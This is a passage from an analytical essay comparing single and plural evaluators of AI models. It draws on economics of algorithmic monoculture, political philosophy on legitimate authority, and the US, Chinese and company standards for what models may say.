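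It is currently hard to assign responsibility when a model passes its tests and later does harm, because the evaluator can blame its limited access and the company can point to the evaluator's approval. The companies that build the most advanced models largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A single public evaluator would have fewer excuses. But responsibility requires only that each verdict have a named evaluator, and different verdicts can have different evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and that evaluators record what they did not examine. Several evaluators could each be held responsible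 for their own findings of this kind.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the most developed defence of monoculture, that bias is easier to trace when every firm hires from one algorithm's ranking. An auditor can then attribute any unfair pattern in who gets jobs to that ranking. Under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

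This advantage applies to biases that somebody thinks to look for. People are more likely to notice an error they don't suspect when another evaluator disagrees, as happened with the errors shared by OpenAI's models in the study by Jo and colleagues.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Evaluator shopping means choosing the evaluator most likely to give a favourable verdict. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of five independent evaluators has an 80% chance of noticing. If the developer can try all five and publish only the best result, the model will pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). With one compulsory evaluator, it will pass 20% of the time. If all five must approve the model, it will pass only 0.03% of the time. The problem is therefore that the developer can choose among the verdicts, and a rule that all of them count would prevent this better than having one evaluator. If the evaluators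 tend to make the same mistakes, the 67% and 0.03% figures both move towards 20%.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, show how competition among evaluators can make their evaluations less accurate. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies' ratings then rose and became worse at predicting default. This is consistent with agencies pleasing the companies they rate for fear of losing them, though Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

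Other evidence suggests that shopping is not the main reason companies seek extra ratings. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) tested three explanations for extra ratings in the corporate bond market and found support for only one, that an additional rating helps to satisfy regulations. The extra ratings added little information about credit quality. More evaluators may therefore add little knowledge, even if they do not lead to much shopping.

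AI developers have an easier way to avoid a bad verdict than shopping for a favourable evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, notes that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. A developer could hide a bad result this way even if there were only one evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties, neither of which requires a single evaluator.

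### False balance and firm limits

False balance means presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. If a few evaluators accepted the claim that vaccines cause autism, a developer trying to satisfy every evaluator might train its model to present both sides. A single scientific standard would rule this out. But pluralistic evaluation protects only defensible verdicts, so evaluators can disagree about whether a doctor may withhold a distressing truth and still all reject the vaccine claim. A single evaluator also risks the opposite error, false certainty. In 1930, an American geologist could have sincerely called it false balance to teach continental drift.

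*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether sceptical users push models into false balance, using 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the models shifted to false balance. When users expressed strong scepticism about climate change, Meta's Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. On vaccines, its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. In longer conversations about climate, it corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. The study tested pressure from users, so it gives only indirect evidence of how pressure from several evaluators would affect models.

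The case for a single rule is strongest where one failure could be catastrophic, as with working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Nobody should settle such a case by averaging scores, because several lenient evaluators could outweigh a strict one. But many people and programs can enforce the same firm limit. If each of three independent monitors misses 10% of dangerous outputs and any of them can block an output, only 0.1% will get through. The three together will also block more harmless outputs, about 14% if each wrongly blocks 5%. That error rate may be acceptable for questions about viruses, but not for essays on the First World War.

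### Exclusion when jobs are limited

Most of the research on shared evaluators concerns hiring. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same firm's software to screen candidates. An applicant whom one employer rejects for a bad reason can usually try another, but if all employers use the same software, the applicant may fail everywhere. In Creel and Hellman's view, a silly criterion, such as purple shoelaces, becomes a moral problem when it shuts someone out of much of the job market, not merely when one employer uses it. Even a criterion that helps employers may then be hard to justify. Using different software may not help, because programs that learn from the same data are likely to reject the same people.

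Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not change how many people go without jobs. Suppose 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply. If the firms share a ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until only ten people are without jobs. If the firms use 90 different rankings, ten people still go without jobs, though probably not the same ten.

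A critic might answer that monoculture is more likely to exclude an entire group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against it than all 90 are. But under polyculture, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can also miss out, because each firm may hire a different favourite. Which system is more dangerous for a group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group last, polyculture gives that group a better chance. If none does, only separate rankings can exclude a whole group.

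The reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under polyculture. They set this case aside because it assumes that polyculture creates jobs.

### Two models that favour separate evaluators

Raghavan had earlier helped to develop one of the main arguments against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

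For example, suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, one good and two equally poor. Each firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared algorithm's figures are 65%, 20% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so they succeed 85% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the second succeeds 70% of the time, by ranking the good candidate either first (60%) or second behind the person just hired (10%). Together they succeed 88% of the time (60% + 0.4 × 70%).

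| Choices | First firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Second firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 44% | 44% |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.25% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Either of the two firms in the table may hire first. Each does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own ranking, but the firm that hires second learns nothing new by consulting it again. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of accuracy in the firms' own rankings, some more accurate algorithm will lead both firms to adopt it and leave them worse off.

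Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found a much larger advantage for separate evaluators when there are many firms. In their model, each firm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error, and firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff set to fill their jobs. A candidate gets a job if their highest score beats the cutoff. With many firms, everyone's highest score is well above their true value, but if the errors follow a bell curve, it is too high by nearly the same amount for everyone. The highest of 1,000 scores, for instance, is typically a little over three standard deviations too high. The highest scores therefore rank the candidates almost correctly, and the firms together hire almost exactly the best people without sharing any information.

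The result depends on the kind of error. If the scores are occasionally wrong by a huge amount, a candidate's highest score reflects luck more than ability, and Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof that polyculture can then do no better than choosing at random. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture also benefits successful applicants, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job.

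### Correlation, markets and ensembles

Hedden and Raghavan have three replies to these models. The first is that both models assume evaluators make independent errors, whereas real evaluators share many errors. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. LLM judges share errors too, as those on Kohli's panel did. Polyculture will therefore do worse in practice than the models predict.

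Their second reply is that firms can choose their source of advice. Peng and Garg compare a world where every firm must use the shared ranking with one where none does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) instead lets each firm pick whichever source serves it best, and proves that the total value of the people hired is then at least half the maximum possible.

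The proof compares the two arrangements firm by firm. When a firm's turn comes, the candidate it would hire in the best arrangement is either still available or already hired by an earlier firm. If the unavailable candidates account for at least half of the best total value, the firms have already secured that much by hiring them. If not, the available candidates account for more than half, and the firms could expect to do at least that well by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

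Hedden and Raghavan regard this as evidence that monoculture does only modest harm. A loss of half would not be modest, though that is the worst case and the loss will often be much smaller. The guarantee also requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without some such limit on bias, the loss can be arbitrarily large. An evaluator that systematically prefers familiar answers to better ones would not meet this condition.

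The third reply, and the most important for AI, is that a single evaluator can be an ensemble, which combines the judgements of many. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms shared one noisy score for each candidate, each used their own noisy scores, or shared the average of all the separate scores. The shared average produced the best hires. Separate scores did slightly worse, and the single noisy score did worse by a larger margin. The average does better than separate scores because every decision uses all the firms' information.

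An ensemble of judges may also be harder to game. A trick that fools one judge barely changes the average, while a real improvement should raise every judge's score. But an ensemble is harder to game only if its judges fall for different tricks, and combining judges who share errors adds little knowledge. Hedden and Raghavan's first reply therefore weakens their third.

They also doubt that ensembles are practical in hiring. One firm may use a personality test and another may read candidates' social media, and a central designer might not think it worth collecting both kinds of data. Asking every hiring manager for an opinion would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. This is less of a problem for LLM judges, because sending an answer to nine of them is cheap, but adding people who know things the models don't is still expensive.

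### When a shared evaluator stops exploring

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a single evaluator may give up on good options too early. They study people who choose, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone begins with the same few results and picks the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all the earlier results, while under polyculture, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results. As in Zollman's model, an unlucky run can make people drop the better option permanently.

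They prove that, over a long enough run, someone who examines all the results is more likely to misidentify the better option under monoculture than when there are several groups. Let w be the chance that a group settles permanently on the worse option, given the results everyone starts with. Under monoculture there is only one group, so the chance of a mistake approaches w. With k groups, it is at most about wᵏ, because every group would have to settle on the worse option. If even one settles on the better option while others settle on the worse, the long records of both show which is better. With w at 20% and three groups, the chance of a mistake falls to at most about 0.8%.

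The theorem is about what an outsider could learn, not how well the groups do. A group that has settled on the worse option will keep choosing it unless somebody compares the groups' records and tells it the result.

Several conditions weaken the result. Platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some options they rate lower, to test their estimates. People with different tastes, or who ignore recommendations, also try neglected options, and a few risk-takers can supply enough evidence for everyone. In hiring, firms cannot all employ the same favourite, so some must try candidates further down the list. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information chose better candidates than either, and left an outsider about as well informed as polyculture did.

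The theorem probably understates the problem for AI training. In the theorem's model, anyone who tries the better option often enough will see that it succeeds more, but an AI system in training receives only the evaluator's score. If the evaluator gives a sound method low scores, trying the method more often will only produce more low scores. More exploration helps only if there is some independent sign of success, such as a program that runs or an experiment that works.

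### From hiring to judging answers

The reply about exclusion does not apply well to AI answers because, unlike job applicants, they do not compete for a fixed number of places. An evaluator can mark any number of answers correct, so rejecting one makes no room for another. Hedden and Raghavan concede a similar point about film awards. Every awards show could name the same best actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would. They expect competition between shows to limit this, since few people would watch a second show with the same winners.

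Suppose a sound but unusual answer has a 30% chance of satisfying any given evaluator. If nine developers train their models against one evaluator, there is a 70% chance that all nine models will learn to avoid the answer. If they use nine independent evaluators, there is a 96% chance that at least one accepts it. But a bad answer with a 10% chance of satisfying each evaluator also has a 61% chance of getting past at least one of the nine. In Peng and Garg's market, more firms mean a higher cutoff, which keeps out poor candidates who got lucky with one firm. Nothing raises the cutoff for answers in this way, so their result in favour of polyculture doesn't carry over directly.

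Some AI systems show only a limited number of their outputs. A chatbot that writes sixteen drafts, for example, may show the user only one. But the same answer can be chosen for every user, whereas a job candidate who takes one job is no longer available for the next.

Creel and Hellman's objection also needs some adjustment, because an answer, unlike a person, cannot be wronged. Rejecting it harms those who would have benefited from reading it. The objection applies more directly when an evaluator judges what people write. If every social network used the same moderation model, someone whose dialect it mistook for abuse would have their posts removed from all of them, and this would not create space for anyone else's posts.

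Competition may protect variety in some kinds of writing. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) uses the word game Scattergories, in which a player might have to name a fish beginning with S and scores only if nobody else gives the same answer. If everyone asks the same chatbot and writes "salmon", nobody scores, so players have a reason to use different chatbots. In Raghavan's model, stronger competition produces more variety, though still less than would be best for the players as a whole. Advertisers and novelists also benefit from differing from their competitors, but a patient asking for the safe dose of a drug wants the right answer, even if everyone else gets it too.

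Developers' incentives also differ from those of employers. An employer can profit by hiring a good candidate whom the shared algorithm has overlooked, but a developer loses marks when its model gives a sound answer that the dominant evaluator rejects. The developer gains only if its customers can recognise the answer's quality themselves, and they often use evaluations because they can't.

### Who would build the ensemble

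An ensemble could give a single evaluator much of the knowledge of many, but somebody has to choose its members and decide how to combine their scores. If the designer averages the scores, one specialist who recognises an unusual proof will be outweighed by eight judges who don't. Taking the highest score, as Hedden and Raghavan suggest for Peng and Garg's market, would get the proof accepted but let one careless judge approve anything. Giving the specialist more weight requires a record of who has been right, which is possible in physics but not in most moral disputes. Hedden and Raghavan themselves point out, in their discussion of exploration, that no social planner can just "choose the right algorithm".

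A single designer can create some of the variety an ensemble needs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) found that one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case, if the mistakes come from random choices during training. The designer can train again with new random choices. For learning methods that meet a certain stability condition, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

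Retraining does not help if the data has a gap. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 comes from an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that background, and every model trained on that sample may then reject such people. Cutting the chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. The training data for an ensemble of AI judges could similarly lack examples of a rare method of proof or a minority's moral outlook. Because the judges would agree, their designer would have no reason to suspect a problem, and the correction would have to come from an outsider who knows what is missing and can get the designer to act.

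## Who has the authority to set the standard

Evaluators can be reliable without being legitimate. Even an ensemble of judges that never made a mistake would leave open the question of who gave its designer the right to decide for everybody else. A retired judge watching a trial may understand the case better than the presiding judge, but only the presiding judge can pass sentence.

An evaluator's legitimacy matters little when people can ignore its verdicts. A magazine that ranks chatbots, for example, has no authority over anyone and doesn't need any. Legitimacy matters much more when a verdict changes the output of other people's models, whether through a law, a contract or training that happened before anyone could object.

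### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully still disagree about how to live because of difficulties he called the burdens of judgement. The case of the doctor who considers withholding a distressing truth shows most of them. The evidence about how patients cope with bad news is complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Concepts such as "harm" are vague at the edges. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may see the case differently from someone who has not. There are also different kinds of considerations on both sides. People can disagree for these reasons without being prejudiced or stupid.

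Rawls concluded that a state should not use its power to impose one comprehensive doctrine, a general outlook on life such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. On the most basic political questions, it should rely on principles that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. A government that required every chatbot to rank honesty above comfort would be taking sides in a dispute that good reasoning cannot settle. On Rawls's view, it could still require accurate answers about vaccines, because public reasoning may rely on uncontroversial scientific findings.

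Critics point out that reasonable people also disagree about justice, and about Rawls's own principle of legitimacy. If disagreement is a reason not to impose a religion, it seems to be a reason not to impose his principle either. His defenders can answer that a person who won't seek terms that others could accept isn't reasonable in Rawls's sense, but then much depends on how he defines "reasonable". Evaluators face the same difficulty when they decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement. A company that lists abortion as contested and climate change as settled may be right about both, but it has already exercised much of its authority by making that list.

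Rawls was also writing about states, which can imprison people. His argument applies to a chatbot company, which has no such power, only to the extent that people lack alternatives to it.

### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund breaks the case for rule by experts into three steps: some political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietitian may know what you should eat without having the right to choose your meals.

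Moving from knowledge to authority requires a further premise, which Estlund argues must be acceptable from every qualified point of view, roughly every reasonable one. He doubts that any list of experts would meet this test. Even if education makes people wiser, educated people may share an unidentified bias that cancels the benefit. LLM judges with correlated errors pose a similar problem.

Accuracy still matters in Estlund's view. A coin toss would be fair, but nobody thinks it should decide a murder trial. A jury's verdict binds people, even when mistaken, partly because juries do better than chance and partly because people with very different outlooks can accept the procedure. By this reasoning, an AI evaluator with authority over others would need both a decent record of accuracy and a selection process that people with very different outlooks can accept.

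The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a rival account in which expertise can be enough. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following it would help people act on their own reasons better than deciding for themselves would. An engineer who trusts a table of safe loads is less likely to build an unsafe bridge, and it hardly matters whether anyone elected the people who compiled the table. Estlund himself accepts that authority sometimes needs no actual consent, as when a flight attendant directs passengers to help the injured after a crash. These replies are convincing where mistakes are dangerous and the expert's record is easy to check, but much less so for moral disputes such as the doctor's dilemma.

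### Arendt on facts and politics

Hannah Arendt's essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) argues for protecting some truths from majorities and governments. If every copy of a mathematical proof disappeared, somebody could eventually work it out again. Facts about the past are more fragile, because they could have been otherwise and people know them only through witnesses and records. Soviet histories left out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, and readers could not have worked it out by reasoning alone.

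Arendt tells a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War, who was asked whom future historians would blame for the war. He replied that he did not know, but was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt thought that debate about such questions is worthless if people can't find out facts such as who invaded whom, so a free society needs courts, universities and newspapers that politicians do not control.

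She also thought that truth has something despotic about it, because people can bargain over opinions and persuade one another, but they can't negotiate over a fact. That is proper for a fact such as the invasion of Belgium. In politics, though, a person forms a good judgement by considering how the matter looks from other people's positions, and someone who presents a judgement as a fact can skip this work and end the argument. A government or company that certifies AI answers as "true" could gain the power to end arguments that citizens ought to be having.

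An obvious objection is that people disagree about where fact ends and judgement begins. It is a fact that German troops entered Belgium in August 1914, and an interpretation that Germany caused the war. The claim that Germany was the aggressor lies somewhere in between. Arendt conceded that each generation may rearrange the facts from its own perspective but held that it may not change them. This distinction helps with Trotsky's erasure from Soviet histories but not with continental drift, where the institutions that should have protected the facts wrongly rejected the theory.

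### Defaults that nobody chose

*Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that generative AI can place one group's way of knowing above others without anyone issuing a ruling. Companies train models on internet text dominated by English-language and Western assumptions, which become the models' defaults. Training compresses this text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Developers then use human ratings and written principles to adjust outputs, which in Abiri and Towfigh's view does not alter the models' underlying knowledge.

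Abiri and Towfigh give the example of a religious school that uses AI to help with its curriculum. The school can choose its own books, but the model comes with a secular Western way of framing questions, and training a replacement would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Existing law offers little help because discrimination law requires a biased decision, minority rights protect institutions against outside pressure, and media law requires an editor. Abiri and Towfigh therefore want the law to govern how companies build models, including their choice of data. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) draw on democratic theory to reach the related conclusion that people affected by AI should have a say in how it develops.

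The claim that training makes the default irreversible seems too strong. As one remedy, Abiri and Towfigh recommend attaching small, community-specific models to an existing base model, which would be futile if nothing could shift the base model's outlook. Some of their evidence also concerns competence more than outlook. On a benchmark they cite, even the best models scored 80.7% in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. That is a serious failing, but the benchmark asks the same questions in every language, so it measures performance by a single standard rather than openness to other standards.

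A harder problem is who would regulate the models. A government that decides what goes into the training data has more influence over a model than one that only inspects its answers, and might use that influence to entrench the majority's outlook. Still, Abiri and Towfigh are right that leaving a model alone is not neutral, because people chose its training text, even if they didn't choose the assumptions in it.

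### The American procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

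The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Abiri and Towfigh discuss what seems to be the same incident, in which Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The order attributes the errors to an ideology that overrode accuracy, while Abiri and Towfigh attribute them to a crude correction to a model that could not detect when diversity fitted the context. Both explanations could be right, and on either one the pictures were historically wrong.

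The first principle mostly requires good habits of inquiry, and few people would object to it. The second is more troubling when read with the order's preamble, which lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and an evaluator that treated the concept as dogma would answer it before looking at the evidence. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

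Later documents have moved away from this wording. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance, restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask how the model performs on paired prompts, such as requests for speeches for and against a tax cut. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

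The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes neutrality a contract term. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is fairer than naming one side's dogmas, but it is too broad if taken literally. The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a truthful model has to disfavour it. The clause does not rank truthfulness and neutrality, so a contracting officer would have to decide which prevails.

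The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has retreated furthest. The first draft of its AI contract clause, in March 2026, named DEI. The June draft dropped that mention and gave companies written notice of any violation, a chance to fix it and access to the government's reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections. BSA, the software industry's trade association, called the draft's implementation of the principles infeasible.

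*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Companies must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may stop using a model at any time. A law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), notes that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

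Other departments have kept the original language. Under a Pentagon memo of 20 October, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the contract wording to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The same model could therefore meet one agency's requirements but not another's.

Defenders of the order have a good case on two points. A government is entitled to decide what it buys with public money, and the order leaves the private market alone. There is also some evidence of a slant. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reports a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only right-leaning ones.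 The figures depend on which questions the newspaper chose and how it classified the answers, and an accurate answer can favour one side. But a pattern this lopsided gives a buyer reason to run tests.

### China's rules and their pass marks

China regulates models that serve the public, regardless of who buys them. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since August 2023. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Their services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image, and must avoid discrimination and false information.

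In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document explaining how providers can show that they comply. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90% of those asked. A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

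A third set contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them, so a provider can't pass by making a model that avoids politics altogether. The model has to give acceptable answers about the political system.

The same document also regulates training data. Providers must sample each source of text and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of core socialist values. Abiri and Towfigh want the law to provide this kind of control over data, but here it serves a single official outlook.

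Officials can defend much of this. Providers know the pass marks in advance, whereas American companies don't know them for the GSA's automated tests. Research models that don't serve the public are exempt. The agencies also responded to some criticism. An early draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version asks only for effective measures to improve accuracy. A defender might add that every country's models reflect its values and that China at least says so openly in its rules.

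That defence works for rules against discrimination or fraud, but not for the requirement to protect the political system, because no evidence could make criticism of that system acceptable. Arendt's worry about Trotsky applies directly. A model that refuses to discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 states nothing false, but if every publicly available model refuses, younger users may never know to ask about it.

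### Scoring Chinese models for state narratives

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the AI centre within NIST, the US standards body, to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That autumn, the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models it tested.

The report is easier to defend as a check on error than a rule about values would be, because it concerns inaccurate claims. DeepSeek's models are also free to download, so other researchers can test them and dispute the result. A buyer in a third country might well want to know which subjects a model has been trained to distort.

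However, the comparison tests only for the Chinese government's narratives, so it can't detect an American model's tendency to repeat the American government's. The same Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, which makes the agency appear less impartial. Calling a statement "misleading" also takes more judgement than calling it "inaccurate", since a true statement can leave out what matters. A fairer test would check every model for several governments' narratives, including Washington's.

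### Companies as standard-setters

Everyone who uses a chatbot encounters its developer's standard, while most people never see a government's standard for AI. OpenAI publishes its standard as the Model Spec. The 2025 version sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. OpenAI lets businesses and users override most of the guidance, but not its fixed limits.

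On contested subjects, the 2025 version endorsed what OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". This is nearly the opposite of keeping a bank of questions to refuse. By default, models were to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, and they could argue for any of them on request.

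OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. This may well produce better answers, but it makes the standard harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone can test whether a model will argue both sides of a question, but OpenAI decides whether it has shown enough respect for human agency, which is more a matter of opinion.

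The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more explicit about where neutrality should stop. Claude should give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms, and be able to make the best case for a position in words that its supporters would recognise. It should generally keep its own opinions on divisive political issues to itself, as professionals who serve the public usually do. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

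This distinction resembles one that Rawls drew, and it is open to the same objection. A person who believes that abortion is murder may see no more reason for a model to be reticent about it than about slavery. Anthropic's staff have to classify the question one way or the other.

The companies' best defence is that a model must behave in some way, so somebody has to choose how. Publishing the choice lets critics attack it, and dissatisfied customers can leave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further in saying that the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". So far, the public's role in shaping it has been limited to sending comments, which OpenAI is free to ignore. Leaving also helps customers less if competing models give much the same answers.

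### The standards compared

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it covers | Is it public? | Who can appeal? | What does refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement rules | White House and federal agencies | Language models sold to agencies, with exemptions | The principles are, but agencies can choose their own tests | Sellers, who get time to fix a violation | Federal sales, and the cost of removing the model |
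| China's rules | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | AI services open to the public in mainland China | The rules and pass marks are, but providers' question banks are not | Providers, through administrative channels | The right to offer the service |
| NIST's scoring | Government staff | Chinese models that NIST selects | The 2025 report is | Nobody, formally | Nothing directly, though a bad score may deter buyers |
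| Model Spec | OpenAI | OpenAI's models | Yes | Nobody outside OpenAI, formally | Users must accept it or switch |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Claude models on general release | Yes | Nobody outside Anthropic, formally | Users must accept it or switch |

People who read the answers cannot make a binding appeal under any of these standards. American agencies must let their users report violations, but the executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Chinese users can complain to the regulators who wrote the rules. Any existing protections mainly cover sellers, whose interests differ from those of readers. A company may find it cheaper to drop a true but awkward answer than to defend it.

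The Chinese and American systems differ most in what a provider loses by refusing to comply. A provider that rejects China's standard loses the whole public market there, while one that rejects the American rules loses one very large customer. The GSA also limits a company's liability for removal costs to 25% of the order, which makes refusal less expensive. But the consequences can spread beyond one contract. Sun Media reports that after Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and told agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not its answers, but a company deciding whether to contest a finding of ideological bias would have reason to take it into account.

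### Policing errors and prescribing conclusions

A standard is a check on factual error if good enough evidence could show that a marked-down answer was right, but it prescribes a conclusion if it requires the same answer whatever the evidence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a well-supported answer would pass even if it embarrassed whoever wrote the standard.

China's rules fail this test on political subjects, though not on fraud or privacy. The American truth-seeking principle passes as written. The Energy Department's version of the neutrality principle also passes if truth takes priority. The original version may not, because it might treat an answer that found strong evidence of systemic racism in some institution as dogma. Much depends on who runs the evaluations, because "unsolicited ideological content" could describe a lecture about politics in reply to a question on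 tax forms, or an accurate statement that an official dislikes.

Some rules, such as a requirement to admit uncertainty or explain both sides, govern how a model answers and leave the conclusion open. These rules are easier to justify to people who disagree with one another, and much of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models on political questions is of this kind. They are not perfectly neutral, because somebody must decide which questions have two sides. But a mistake about that is easier to tolerate, since the reader at least sees the argument that might show it was wrong.

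## What makes an evaluation pluralistic

Even when the rules don't prescribe a conclusion, somebody has to score the answers. If a model sets out both sides of the doctor's dilemma, an evaluator has to decide which views the answer should include and whether a one-sided answer can ever pass. Researchers have tried several evaluation methods that allow more than one defensible verdict, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

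### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do.

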